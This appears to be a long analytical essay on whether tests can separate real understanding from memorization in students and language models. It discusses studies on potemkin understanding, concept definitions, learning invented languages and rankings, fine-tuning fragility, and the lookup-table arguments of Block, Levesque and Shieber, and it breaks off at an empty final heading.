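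In a typical textbook problem, someone throws a ball straight up at 20 metres per second, and students have to work out how high it rises. A student who knows the formula squares 20, divides by twice the strength of gravity (about 2 × 10) and gets 20 metres. A teacher might then ask which forces act on the ball as it rises. If we ignore air resistance, gravity is the only one, but students often add an upward force left over from the throw. They still calculate the height correctly because they can use the formula without listing the forces.

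Kim and Pak's result doesn't show that solving problems is useless. Students can't have remembered very accurately how many problems they had solved, and errors in the count would weaken any correlation. Students who struggle may also do more exercises. Even the least practised students had solved about 300 problems, so the study can't show what the first few hundred taught them.

The most famous example is an anecdote in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (Feynman, 1997). Feynman recalls teaching physics in Brazil to students who knew the definition of Brewster's angle, the angle at which light reflecting off a material is completely polarized, meaning that its waves all vibrate in one direction. They could also say which direction. He gave them strips of polaroid, which lets through only light polarized one way, and asked how they could find out which way that was. Even when he hinted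 that they should look at the light reflecting off the bay outside, nobody saw the connection. He concluded that they had never learned that a "medium with an index" could mean water.

At an oral exam, Feynman heard a student define diamagnetism perfectly. The student also worked out how far a ray of light shifts sideways when it passes through a sheet of material of a given thickness and index, a measure of how strongly the material bends light. Afterwards Feynman asked the student for an example of a diamagnetic substance, and he couldn't give one. That is weak evidence that he didn't understand the definition, because someone can know what a word means without remembering an example. Feynman then asked what would happen to the image if he looked at something through a glass book and tilted it. The student said the image would turn by twice the angle, which is what happens with a mirror.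 This answer is stronger evidence, because he had just solved the same problem for a material with an index and evidently didn't realize that glass is such a material.

These are one man's recollections, told to support an argument against rote teaching, so they can't show how many Brazilian students were like this. But they illustrate a good kind of follow-up question, one that replaces the technical term with an ordinary object and tests whether the student still knows what to do.

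### Why a few questions are usually enough

Correct answers and definitions can both mislead, but *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work because people misunderstand things in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku. A teacher who knows the usual mistakes can write questions that catch them.

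They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Any person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have the right concept. "Minimal" means that every question in the set is necessary.

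Suppose people make only two mistakes about haikus. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem counts. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone set, because both groups will call it a haiku and only people who know the rule will reject it. Suppose a computer program accepts any three-line poem with seven syllables in the middle line. It passes because it also rejects the 5-8-5 poem, but it would accept a poem with lines of two, seven and nine syllables. Hardly anyone would make that mistake, so no teacher would think of testing for it.

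Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. They write F_l for the interpretations that language models might hold, and conclude that keystone questions are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

That condition is stricter than necessary. A program that called every text a haiku would misunderstand haikus in a way no person does, but it would still fail the test because it would accept the 5-8-5 poem. The test remains valid even if models make strange mistakes, as long as each mistake leads to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. The argument therefore identifies an assumption behind using human exams on models, but only experiments can show whether models violate it.

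### Correct definitions and wrong examples

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models from 2024 or early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases.

The models then had to use the concepts in three ways: classifying examples as fitting the concept or not, generating examples that met extra conditions, and editing examples, by completing or changing them, so that they did or did not fit.

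The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When the definition was correct, the reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

The figure of 0.55 is twice the share of classifying questions that the models got wrong, which was 27.5%. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them wrong, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The other two rates were not doubled, so the models failed 40% of the generating and editing tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the doubling but halves all three rates, which understates the failure rates for generating and editing by half.

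In one example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to finish the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft", which nearly rhymes with the endings of the second and fourth lines, "frost" and "lost". Asked separately whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. A person writing in a hurry could make the same mistake and admit it when asked, although the researchers say that no human would give this combination of answers. A model would be different if it made such mistakes far more often than people who can give the same explanation.

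### Can people use what they define?

The experiment relies on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Research on mathematics students suggests that this is not always true. Stevens's *Concept Image* describes a 1989 study in which Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus asked 271 college students and 36 junior high school teachers what a function is and whether various examples were functions. A function assigns to each member of one set exactly one member of another. This definition allows a graph to have gaps, or different formulas for different parts, but respondents gave both as reasons for rejecting examples.

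Some people who gave the correct definition of a function didn't use it when they judged the examples. They seem to have relied instead on a picture of a typical function from their textbooks. Vinner and Dreyfus found this less often among students who took more advanced mathematics.

In an earlier study by David Tall and Vinner, students' definitions matched their use better. Three of the four students who gave a correct formal definition of a limit also applied it. Four students are too few to tell how common this is, but the two studies together suggest that a correct definition is decent evidence of understanding in people, though not the guarantee that a keystone requires.

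Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a teacher might also want to see a student apply a definition a few times, so they tried requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that met this standard did only modestly better on further questions. However, a model counted as understanding a concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time, so this measure can make a fairly reliable model look poor.

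The researchers didn't give people any of the tasks for comparison. The LessWrong post also criticizes this omission, though its author guesses that people who know the definitions would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time. The study therefore shows that these models often couldn't use concepts they had defined, but it doesn't show that their failures differed from people's.

### How labels and difficulty affect the failure rates

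The results vary too much by subject for a single failure rate to summarize them well. The table gives the average error rates of the seven models, with the doubling removed from the classifying results.

| Errors after a correct definition (%) | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

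The models were good at writing examples of psychological biases but poor at recognizing them. The examples they had to classify came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one post, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend is secretive and guards her phone. Sensible readers could disagree about whether he shows naive cynicism, a tendency to assume that other people are more selfish than oneself.

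Three psychologists judged each post, and the majority decided the correct answer. If each psychologist were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. A perfect model would then appear to get about 10% of the questions wrong, which the study would report as a failure rate of 0.2. But unclear labels can't explain all the errors, because the models also got about a fifth of the game theory examples wrong. Economics PhD students wrote those examples, and the right answer is usually a matter of logic.

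The high error rate for generating game theory examples probably has more to do with the difficulty of the tasks. One task was to fill a three-by-three table with different payoffs so that it had a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone could understand that perfectly and still struggle to build the table. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every task of this type for which they had given a correct definition, while Claude 3.5 failed 22%. There were at most nine such tasks per model, so one more success or failure would change a model's rate by at least 11 percentage points.

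Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry about difficulty by giving examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. They chose the examples for this purpose, so the examples show that models make such mistakes but not how often.

### Models and people who contradict themselves

A further experiment needed no human labels. Nine models each wrote five true and five false examples of every concept, then judged their own examples in a separate conversation. On average, their judgments contradicted their original labels 11% of the time. The rate ranged from under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model, to 32% for GPT-4o.

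Mancoridis and colleagues take this as a sign that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept, instead of one consistent but mistaken idea. Benny's methods for fractions and decimals were wrong but consistent, which fits their account of human misunderstanding. Yet Benny also told Erlwanger that 2 plus three tenths was .5 in decimals, 2.3 in pictures and 2 3/10 in fractions. Vinner and Dreyfus's students similarly kept a correct definition alongside a conflicting mental image. People can hold contradictory ideas for years if nothing makes them compare those ideas.

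The researchers also had each model write and answer new questions related to ones it had answered correctly. The model deliberately made some of its answers slightly wrong, then graded them all. The models graded 31% incorrectly. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected the answer. Many people who know what a cousin is would lose count here too. o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about its own examples but got 33% of these grades wrong, so the two experiments must measure different weaknesses.

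### Results from newer models

Current models may fail far less often than these rates suggest. Later studies used different tasks, so their results can't directly update the rates, but they show that a gap between understanding and use remains and is smaller in stronger models.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights and the constraints people live under. All 15 scored higher for comprehending a person's situation than for working out what it allowed the person to do. The gap was 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, 12% to 13% for the next three models and 28% to 37% for the weakest four. Some of the gap may reflect stricter marking of the second skill, but the same marking applied to every model, so the strictness can't explain why the weaker models had larger gaps.

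*KLEAR* (2026) gives clearer evidence because it kept the required knowledge the same while making it harder to apply. Seven of eight models did worse at the highest of three difficulty levels than at the middle one. When the researchers supplied the knowledge, accuracy at the middle level rose to between 83% and 100% for all but one model, but at the highest level it was still between 63% and 94%. Telling the models how to apply the knowledge added another 3 to 15 points. So some errors came from failing to use facts the models had been given. People would probably also find the highest level harder, so this is not evidence that models misunderstand in a way people do not.

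Evidence is mixed on whether models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday problem often caused both people and models to make mistakes. Both could correctly say that soup gets warmer in one situation, but answered incorrectly when the soup was on a table and should have got colder. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes some errors that resemble human biases and others that people normally avoid. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models described abstract concepts with more verbal associations and fewer references to feelings and other inner states than people did, and larger models were no closer to people. But someone can describe a concept in an unusual way and still apply it correctly.

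Even when models share many human mistakes, one unfamiliar mistake can invalidate an exam if the questions don't catch it. Teachers learned over many years which mistakes pupils make, and testers would need to collect models' mistakes in the same way and write questions to detect them.

Even then, a mistake can be hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would reject altered definitions. The altered definition of standby redundancy, in which a backup takes over when the main component fails, omitted the words "in a primary element". Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 that reason before answering accepted it. The researchers suggest that these models filled the gap from what they already knew, while models that did not reason took the definition more literally. An expert reading quickly might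 fill the gap too, so accepting the faulty definition could be a sign of knowing the term well.

### What an explanation adds

A correct explanation is good evidence of understanding only if someone who lacks understanding would rarely produce it. Suppose 90% of pupils who can use a concept can define it, and so can 30% of those who can't use it. A pupil who can use the concept is then three times as likely to define it correctly as one who can't. Now suppose a model correctly defines 95% of the concepts it can use and 93% of those it can't. A correct definition from the model is then almost no evidence that it can use the concept.

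A language model is probably closer to the second case, because its training text contains a vast number of definitions, textbook explanations and worked solutions, as well as explanations of why common misconceptions are wrong. In Mancoridis and colleagues' study, 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct, which suggests that definitions do little to distinguish models that understand a concept from those that don't. Fluency is even less informative, since models learn to write fluently about almost everything.

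Explanations are more useful when a tester compares them with what the person or model does next. Benny's explanation predicted that he would answer 7.41 for 7.48 − 7, and he did, so a teacher could trust it as a description of his method and correct the rule. GPT-4o's explanation of the ABAB rhyme scheme predicted a rhyme for "out", but the model wrote "soft". A single miss would be more like a slip, but if the model did this repeatedly, its explanation would be a poor guide to how it wrote verse, however well it described the rule.

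The tester should also make sure that the task requires the concept and not just careful execution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model states the correct algorithm for a problem but fails to carry it out. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes such failures to the way models learn to explain and to execute through separate, uncoordinated pathways. But a teacher who can explain long multiplication may slip when multiplying two ten-digit numbers in her head. If a model can write a program that carries out the steps correctly, as phi-2 did with school mathematics problems, its failure to carry them out unaided is weak evidence that it misunderstood the method.

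A tester could check whether a model understands Pareto-optimality by describing how two flatmates divide their chores, without naming the concept, and asking whether any swap would make one better off and neither worse off. The tester could then ask why, change one flatmate's preferences so that the stated reason no longer applies, and ask again. A memorized definition would help with the first question only if the model recognized the concept in the chores, and it would not be enough for the last question unless the model could work out the effect of the new preferences.

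## Does learning something new reveal how the old material was learned?

Explanations, changed questions and audit tests all measure what someone can do on the day of the test. Two people with equal scores may differ in how quickly they learn the next topic, or in how much they can still do after studying something else. Suppose the schoolgirl and her teacher both name the weekdays of a hundred dates correctly. A tester then asks them to learn an invented calendar with a leap day every five years instead of every four. The teacher needs only to hear the new rule, because he knows which part of the calculation counts the leap days. The schoolgirl may need someone to show her a new set of steps. The tester can compare how much help each of them needs.

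### Preparation for future learning

Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), call the usual transfer test "sequestered problem solving". Like jurors kept away from outside information, test-takers have no books, colleagues or feedback, and they can't revise their answers. Bransford and Schwartz recommend also testing preparation for future learning, which is how well someone can learn when help is available. Employers, for example, expect a new recruit to learn the job after she starts, not to know everything on the first day.

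In one of their studies, fifth-graders and college students wrote plans to save the bald eagle from extinction. Both groups' plans were very poor. For instance, none of the college students mentioned that eaglets can become attached to the people who feed them. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would want to find out, the fifth-graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as how big they are and what they eat. The college students were much more likely to ask about habitats and predators. Those questions suggest that the college students would have learned more from a book about eagles, but the researchers didn't test this. The college students were also years older, so the difference may not have come from their schooling.

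In an experiment published in 1998, Schwartz and Bransford tested how college students' earlier study affected what they learned from a lecture. One group looked for patterns in simplified results from classic memory experiments. Another group summarized a textbook chapter that described and explained the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture on the subject and predicted the results of a new experiment. The students who had looked for patterns did much better, even though the others had already read the explanation. A third group looked for patterns twice, heard no lecture, and did very poorly. Testing only the third group would therefore have made looking for patterns seem useless.

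Schwartz and Moore tried something similar in statistics. They showed students two sets of numbers, {2, 4, 6, 8, 10} and {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}, which both average 6, and asked them to invent a formula for how spread out a set is. Many subtracted the lowest number from the highest, which gives 8 for the first set and 4 for the second. The researchers then showed them {2, 2, 10, 10}. Subtracting gives 8 again, even though every number in this set is 4 away from the average and those in the first set are only 2.4 away on average. The standard deviation is higher for the new set (4.0) than for the first (about 2.8). In early results, students who first invented faulty formulas were better at judging the strengths and weaknesses of unfamiliar formulas than students who learned the standard one from the start.

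These experiments compare ways of teaching, which is easier than judging how well one person understood the old material. If one pupil learns the invented calendar faster than another, she may have understood the ordinary calendar better, or she may be cleverer, keener or better at arithmetic.

### A savant learns an invented language

Christopher, a British savant, could translate from about 16 languages into English, but he lived in an institution because he couldn't look after himself. Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993) report in *Learning the impossible* that he scored between 89 and 102 on verbal intelligence tests, where 100 is average, but between 40 and 75 on nonverbal ones. They taught him two new languages so that they could watch him learn and control which examples he saw.

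The first was Berber, spoken in Morocco and neighbouring countries. Within minutes, Christopher worked out from two relevant examples how to change a verb from its feminine to its masculine form. Most beginners ignore such details. But when he translated into Berber, he usually kept English word order. Only one of his first 20 sentences began with the verb, although nearly all the examples he had seen did. Berber allows both orders, so this was not a mistake.

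The second language, Epun, was invented. Its first lessons contained only ordinary grammar, which Christopher soon mastered. The researchers then added rules that, as far as they knew, no human language has. Epun makes a sentence negative by moving the verb in front of the subject, without any word for "not". In the past tense, the object moves to the front. With English words, it would look like this:

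| Meaning | Epun word order |
|---|---|
| The boy reads the book | The boy reads the book |
| The boy doesn't read the book | Reads the boy the book |
| The boy read the book | The book the boy read |
| The boy didn't read the book | The book read the boy |

The exercise sheet stated the rules for both the past tense and negatives. Christopher still made mistakes in all six past-tense sentences that had an object, and in all seven in the next set, usually by leaving the object at the end. He got five of the first eight negative sentences wrong, but then began to improve. Four first-year linguistics students who learned Epun for comparison made no mistakes with negatives, and only one made many with the past tense.

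After about nine months, the researchers introduced an ending, "-nog", that adds emphasis and always attaches to the third word of the sentence or clause. In English, this would give "The man went-nog yesterday" but "John went yesterday-nog". This time they gave only examples, and neither Christopher nor the students worked out the rule. The students tried to link the ending to particular kinds of word or phrase, as a linguist would. Smith and colleagues suggest that people with less training in linguistics might have thought of counting.

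In a later account, Smith and Tsimpli explain that they had expected this contrast. They thought Christopher learned languages through a mental faculty that handles only the kinds of rule found in human languages, while students could solve the other kinds by "raw intelligence". His results with the past tense fit that prediction, but a simpler explanation is that he found English word order hard to give up, as he may also have done in Berber, a natural language where he kept to it too. Teaching him a natural language that normally puts the object first would have helped to separate the two explanations.

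His progress with negatives may also have depended on what he already knew. Smith and colleagues point out that Greek, the language he was studying most at the time, puts its negative word first and draws the verb towards it. None of his languages moved the object to the front in the past tense. If he relied on Greek, he was adapting a familiar pattern, which is closer to using a template than to working out a new rule.

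In *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind*, a critical review of a book about Christopher, Bates (1997) doubts that his case shows language is independent of general intelligence. She estimates that his nonverbal ability matched that of a child between five and ten. Since children learn most of their grammar before they are three, he had more than enough general ability to do the same. His talent for foreign languages need not come from a special faculty either, because he had been obsessed with them since he was six or seven. Bates compares him to an ordinary college student who learned to remember strings of almost 80 digits after about 230 hours of practice.

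Christopher's results show that someone can learn many languages and still fail to apply a simple rule he has read. Testing him only on the languages he already knew would not have revealed this. However, one savant and four students can't show how other people learn languages.

### The same puzzles in a new alphabet

Researchers have tried a similar test on language models by moving a familiar kind of puzzle to unfamiliar symbols. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave letter puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. In one puzzle, "a b" changes to "a c", and the solver has to change "g h" in the same way. The usual answer is "g i", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

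The researchers then used the Greek alphabet, which the children didn't know, and an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. Everyone could see the symbols in order, so a child could find what came after "%" by looking along the list.

| Correct answers (%) | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
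| Claude-3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models beat the children's average with Latin letters, but all four fell well below it with symbols. The children did about equally well with all three alphabets, so their ability to solve the puzzles did not depend on knowing the letters.

To find out what went wrong, Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately. The models could repeat a symbol in any of the alphabets, which doesn't require knowing the order. With the invented alphabet, they had trouble moving one place back or two places forward. Yet Claude-3.5 did well in all three alphabets when asked which symbol came before or after another. It could find its place in the list but often failed to use that ability in a puzzle.

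Some of the "wrong" answers were defensible. If "a b" changes to "a c", someone could reasonably change "g h" to "g c" by replacing the last letter with "c". People never answered in this literal way, but the models did in 5% to 21% of their answers. The reported shares combine the three alphabets, so they don't show how much of the drop with symbols came from literal answers.

A more serious problem is that the researchers limited each reply to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). That left the models no room to number the symbols or count along the list, while the children could take their time. Stevenson and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-4 solved such puzzles by writing and running a program that gave each symbol a number. They regard this as very different from what children do, but it still suggests that GPT-4 could work out what the puzzle required. The scores also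 come from 2024 models answering without written reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how current models would do.

### Teaching people and models the same facts

The models in the alphabet study had access to the new material while they answered. Fine-tuning is closer to what people usually mean by learning, because the model has to answer later without that access. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), Han and McClelland taught people a set of invented facts and fine-tuned three models on the same facts.

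The facts were a ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by chess ability. Suppose the order was Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley, Kennedy. Learners judged statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and were then told whether their answers were right. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order until the test, which added reversed statements, such as "Einstein is worse than Lincoln", and comparisons between people further apart, such as Lincoln and Roosevelt.

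By the end of training, the models got every practised statement right, and the people got about 97% right. On the full test, people averaged 90% when Einstein ranked above Presley and 86% when Presley ranked above Einstein. The fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73%. On reversed statements, the models did no better than guessing, although each statement followed directly from a fact they had learned perfectly.

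The comparison favors people somewhat, because Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 participants for not learning the original statements well enough. This exclusion makes sense if the aim is to see what learners do with facts they know, but it also removes the weakest learners. None of the models' training runs were excluded for this reason, since they all reached 100%.

When Han and McClelland wrote the whole ranking in the prompt, one of the same models, without fine-tuning, answered every question correctly, so the models' failure was not an inability to reason about rankings. Fine-tuning had taught the models separate facts but had not joined them into an order that they could use in the test.

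Many participants had made such a ranking without being told to. Of the 54 who remained, 37 said they had a ranking clearly in mind during the test. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the others, and took about as long over new comparisons as over the statements they had practised. The others slowed down on reversed statements and on most of the longer comparisons, presumably because they had to combine separate facts. But participants described their methods only after the test, so some may have said they had used a ranking because the test had gone well.

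In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a model that had memorized pairs of names needed only a little more training before it could use them to answer questions. Han and McClelland did not test what the chess models could learn next, but a tester could similarly train them to reverse statements about one pair of names, then ask about the other pairs. If the models could now reverse those too, the facts they had learned by rote would have prepared them for later learning.

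### How well an old skill survives new training

New learning can also damage an old skill. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, tested whether the damage depends on how a model learned the skill. Sheikh started with a model that already solved 94.7% of 221 competition mathematics problems when it reasoned in writing, then trained three copies on the model's own correct solutions to other problems. This training mainly taught the copies to reason before answering. It taught them no new mathematics, because the solutions were the model's own.

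Each copy trained on 4,480 solutions, counting repeats. The drilled model trained on the same 579 solutions about eight times each, while the once-trained model trained on 4,480 different ones. The fresh-solution model trained on the same 579 problems as the drilled model, and as often, but with a new solution each time. All three then trained on 8,544 everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. In two harsher tests, separate copies were trained more briefly but more aggressively, either on some of the same instructions or on puzzles whose answers came without any reasoning.

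| Problems solved (%) | Drilled | Once-trained | Fresh-solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reasoning training | 95.4 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| After everyday instructions | 86.0 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| After harsher training on instructions | 59.3 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| After harsher training on bare answers | 22.5 | 94.8 | 94.2 |

After the everyday instructions, the drilled model lost 9.4 points and the once-trained model gained 0.2, a difference of 9.6 points with a margin of error of about three. The damage came from repeating the same texts rather than from practising on too few problems, because the fresh-solution model practised on exactly the same problems and lost nothing.

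Another possibility is that the drilled model could still reason but no longer did so unprompted. Sheikh prevented this from affecting the scores by starting every answer with the marker that opens a model's written reasoning. Even then, the drilled model often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself.

The drilled model also did worst in two further runs, when the experiment used a larger model or one from another family, and on an arithmetic game. The size of the effect was much less consistent. After the harsher training on instructions, the drilled model's extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, depending on the run and the set of problems. In the main experiment, models that had seen each solution only about three times were barely affected.

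### Why a new adapter helped

Sheikh put the reasoning training into an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes how a model behaves while its original numbers stay fixed. The later training on everyday instructions adjusted the same adapter. When Sheikh instead merged the drilled adapter into the model and started a new one for the everyday instructions, the drilled model did not get worse, scoring 95.7% before that training and 96.2% after.

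A possible reason lies in how the adapter works. It adds the product of two tables of numbers, *U* and *V*, to the model's own numbers. If a training step changes the tables by Δ*U* and Δ*V*, the product changes by approximately:

*U*Δ*V* + Δ*UV*

The larger *U* is, the more the same change in *V* alters the model. Repetition made the drilled model's *U* about twice as large as the once-trained model's, and later training moved its weights about 1.6 times as far. A new adapter starts with *U* at zero, so training one moves every model by about the same amount.

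Sheikh presents this as only a possible explanation, and it can't be a complete one. Even with a new adapter, the harsher training on instructions left the drilled model at 86.4% and the once-trained model at 95.1%. That result comes from a single run, but it suggests that repetition had made both the model itself and its adapter more fragile.

### Fragility is not a lack of understanding

The lost skill came back quickly. The harsher training on instructions had cut the drilled model's score to 59.3%, but five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap between it and the once-trained model. The original reasoning training had taken 140 updates, each a single adjustment of the adapter. The five updates used mathematics problems, so they might have retaught the model some mathematics. To check this, Sheikh also tried examples that showed how to reason but contained almost no mathematics,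 and twenty updates with these worked just as well.

Sheikh concludes that the later training suppressed the model's reasoning without erasing it. The drilled model could solve the problems before the repetition began, and it still had most of that ability when its score was lowest. The experiment therefore measures how fragile the ability was, not whether the model understood the mathematics. A tester who saw only the 59.3% might have decided that the model had never understood it, but the drop does not support that conclusion.

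Fragility isn't a reliable sign of repetition either. Sheikh also taught models to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited amount of writing, which the original model could hardly do. Repetition mainly slowed this learning. After training, the drilled model solved 37.9% of new problems, compared with 66.3% for the once-trained model. In a gentler round of later training, the fresh-solution model lost the most, so a tester who took the biggest loss as a sign of rote learning would have picked the wrong model.

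Outsiders would find the test even harder to use. Developers often merge the adapter before they release a model, and the merged drilled model held up as well as the once-trained one after training on everyday instructions. Harsher training might expose the drilling, but it can also ruin models that have not seen the same solutions repeatedly. With new adapters, training on bare answers left the drilled model at 3.5%, the once-trained model at 13.3% and the fresh-solution model at 35.4%. Someone with only one of these models couldn't tell from its low score how it had learned.

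## Can a finite test ever rule out memorization?

Whatever question a tester adds, a sceptic can reply that the person or model might have memorized that answer too. Nobody could refute this if memory were unlimited. But brains and computers have limited memory, and in some subjects a tester can calculate whether all the answers would fit.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, considered a stricter standard that doesn't depend on how easily a judge is fooled. On this standard, something is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason, if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone types. Block argued that even this ability is not enough:

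1. English has a limited number of words, and people can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. In principle, a large team could list every such conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Block suggests writing what his Aunt Bertha might say.
3. A simple machine could converse by using the list. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.
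4. The machine would therefore reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
5. But it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply.
6. So replying sensibly does not guarantee intelligence, and it also matters how the replies are produced.

To support the fifth step, Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the games are no evidence of his own ability. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the last step, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior matters, not its internal process.

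Making the test longer doesn't help in principle, because the programmers could prepare for a longer one. Keeping the length secret doesn't help much either. A test of unlimited length would exhaust the machine's prepared conversation, but no person could pass it, because people die.

The obvious objection is that the list would be too large to exist. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in 10^1500 ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair defence of his argument, but a tester usually wants to know how a particular person or model got its answers, and can rule out a machine that could never exist.

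### Adding up twenty numbers

The computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, made the size of the list central to his argument. He was mainly answering John Searle, who had imagined sitting in a room and following a book of instructions to reply to messages in Chinese. Searle's replies would seem fluent, although he knew no Chinese. Levesque objected that the argument depends on what the book contains, which nobody can describe, so he replaced Chinese with addition.

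In Levesque's version, a man who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. His book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number tells him which chapter to open, the second which section, and the last leads him to the total. Levesque agrees that this man is not adding, but the book would need 10^200 entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. Since the order of the numbers doesn't change the total, a book that ignored order would need only about 4 × 10^181 entries, which is still impossible.

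A smaller book could hold 10^20 of the answers, but the chance that it would contain the answer for a randomly chosen list is 1 in 10^180. The list has to be chosen at random because a tester who makes up her own lists may favour simple ones, such as twenty copies of 1,111,111,111, and someone could prepare for those.

Levesque then describes a book that would work and is no longer than a pamphlet. It contains a table of the sums of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and instructions for adding each column and carrying to the next. He says that a man who memorizes it really is adding, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't know that the symbols are numbers.

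Levesque distinguishes adding from looking up answers by whether the method extends to new cases, not by the size of the memorized table. He also imagines a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, about 10^20 answers, which he thought was at the limit of what people could build in 2009. Someone who only looks up pairs in it is not adding, but someone who uses it repeatedly to total a list of twenty numbers is, because the same method would work for a list of any length. The method treats ten digits as one very large digit.

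He concludes that a long, unrestricted conversation must be even harder to fake than a sum. This step is less convincing, because a remark, unlike a sum, has many acceptable replies. Block describes a 200-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program could respond to sentences Weizenbaum had never considered, without understanding them or storing a list of conversations. It seldom fooled people for long if they were trying to find its limits, but a better collection of tricks might fool them for longer.

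### From a sample to a probability

A tester can't ask about all 10^200 lists, so she has to judge from a sample. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, shows how to do this and how sure she can be. Suppose she wants to exclude anyone who could answer no more than half of all possible questions, and she sets the pass mark at 75%. If she picks *k* questions at random, the chance that such a person passes by luck is less than:

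e^(−*k*/16)

With 100 questions, the probability is about 1 in 500. With 300 it is about 1 in 140 million, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. Shieber gives 1 in 10 billion for 300 questions, which doesn't match his formula.

A pass is therefore very good evidence that the test-taker could answer most of the questions nobody asked. The next step is to show that it could not have stored all those answers. Shieber estimates that the universe could hold at most 10^200 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. English text carries about one bit per character, so there are more than 10^200 possible passages of about 670 characters, or 140 words. People can say that much in less than a minute. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the possible passages of about 800 words would still outnumber the bits. So a machine like Block's could not store a reply to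 everything a judge might say in five minutes.

Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case his list could fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that, according to modern physics, any region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides.

Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have shown that anyone who passes is intelligent. His method also requires a random sample, which is easy to get for sums but not for conversation. Judges tend to ask similar things, such as where someone grew up or what they think of a poem. Exams are also predictable, and coaching schools rely on this. Someone could store answers to the few thousand questions that examiners are likely to ask, even if examiners could ask an astronomical number.

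### How much a language model can store

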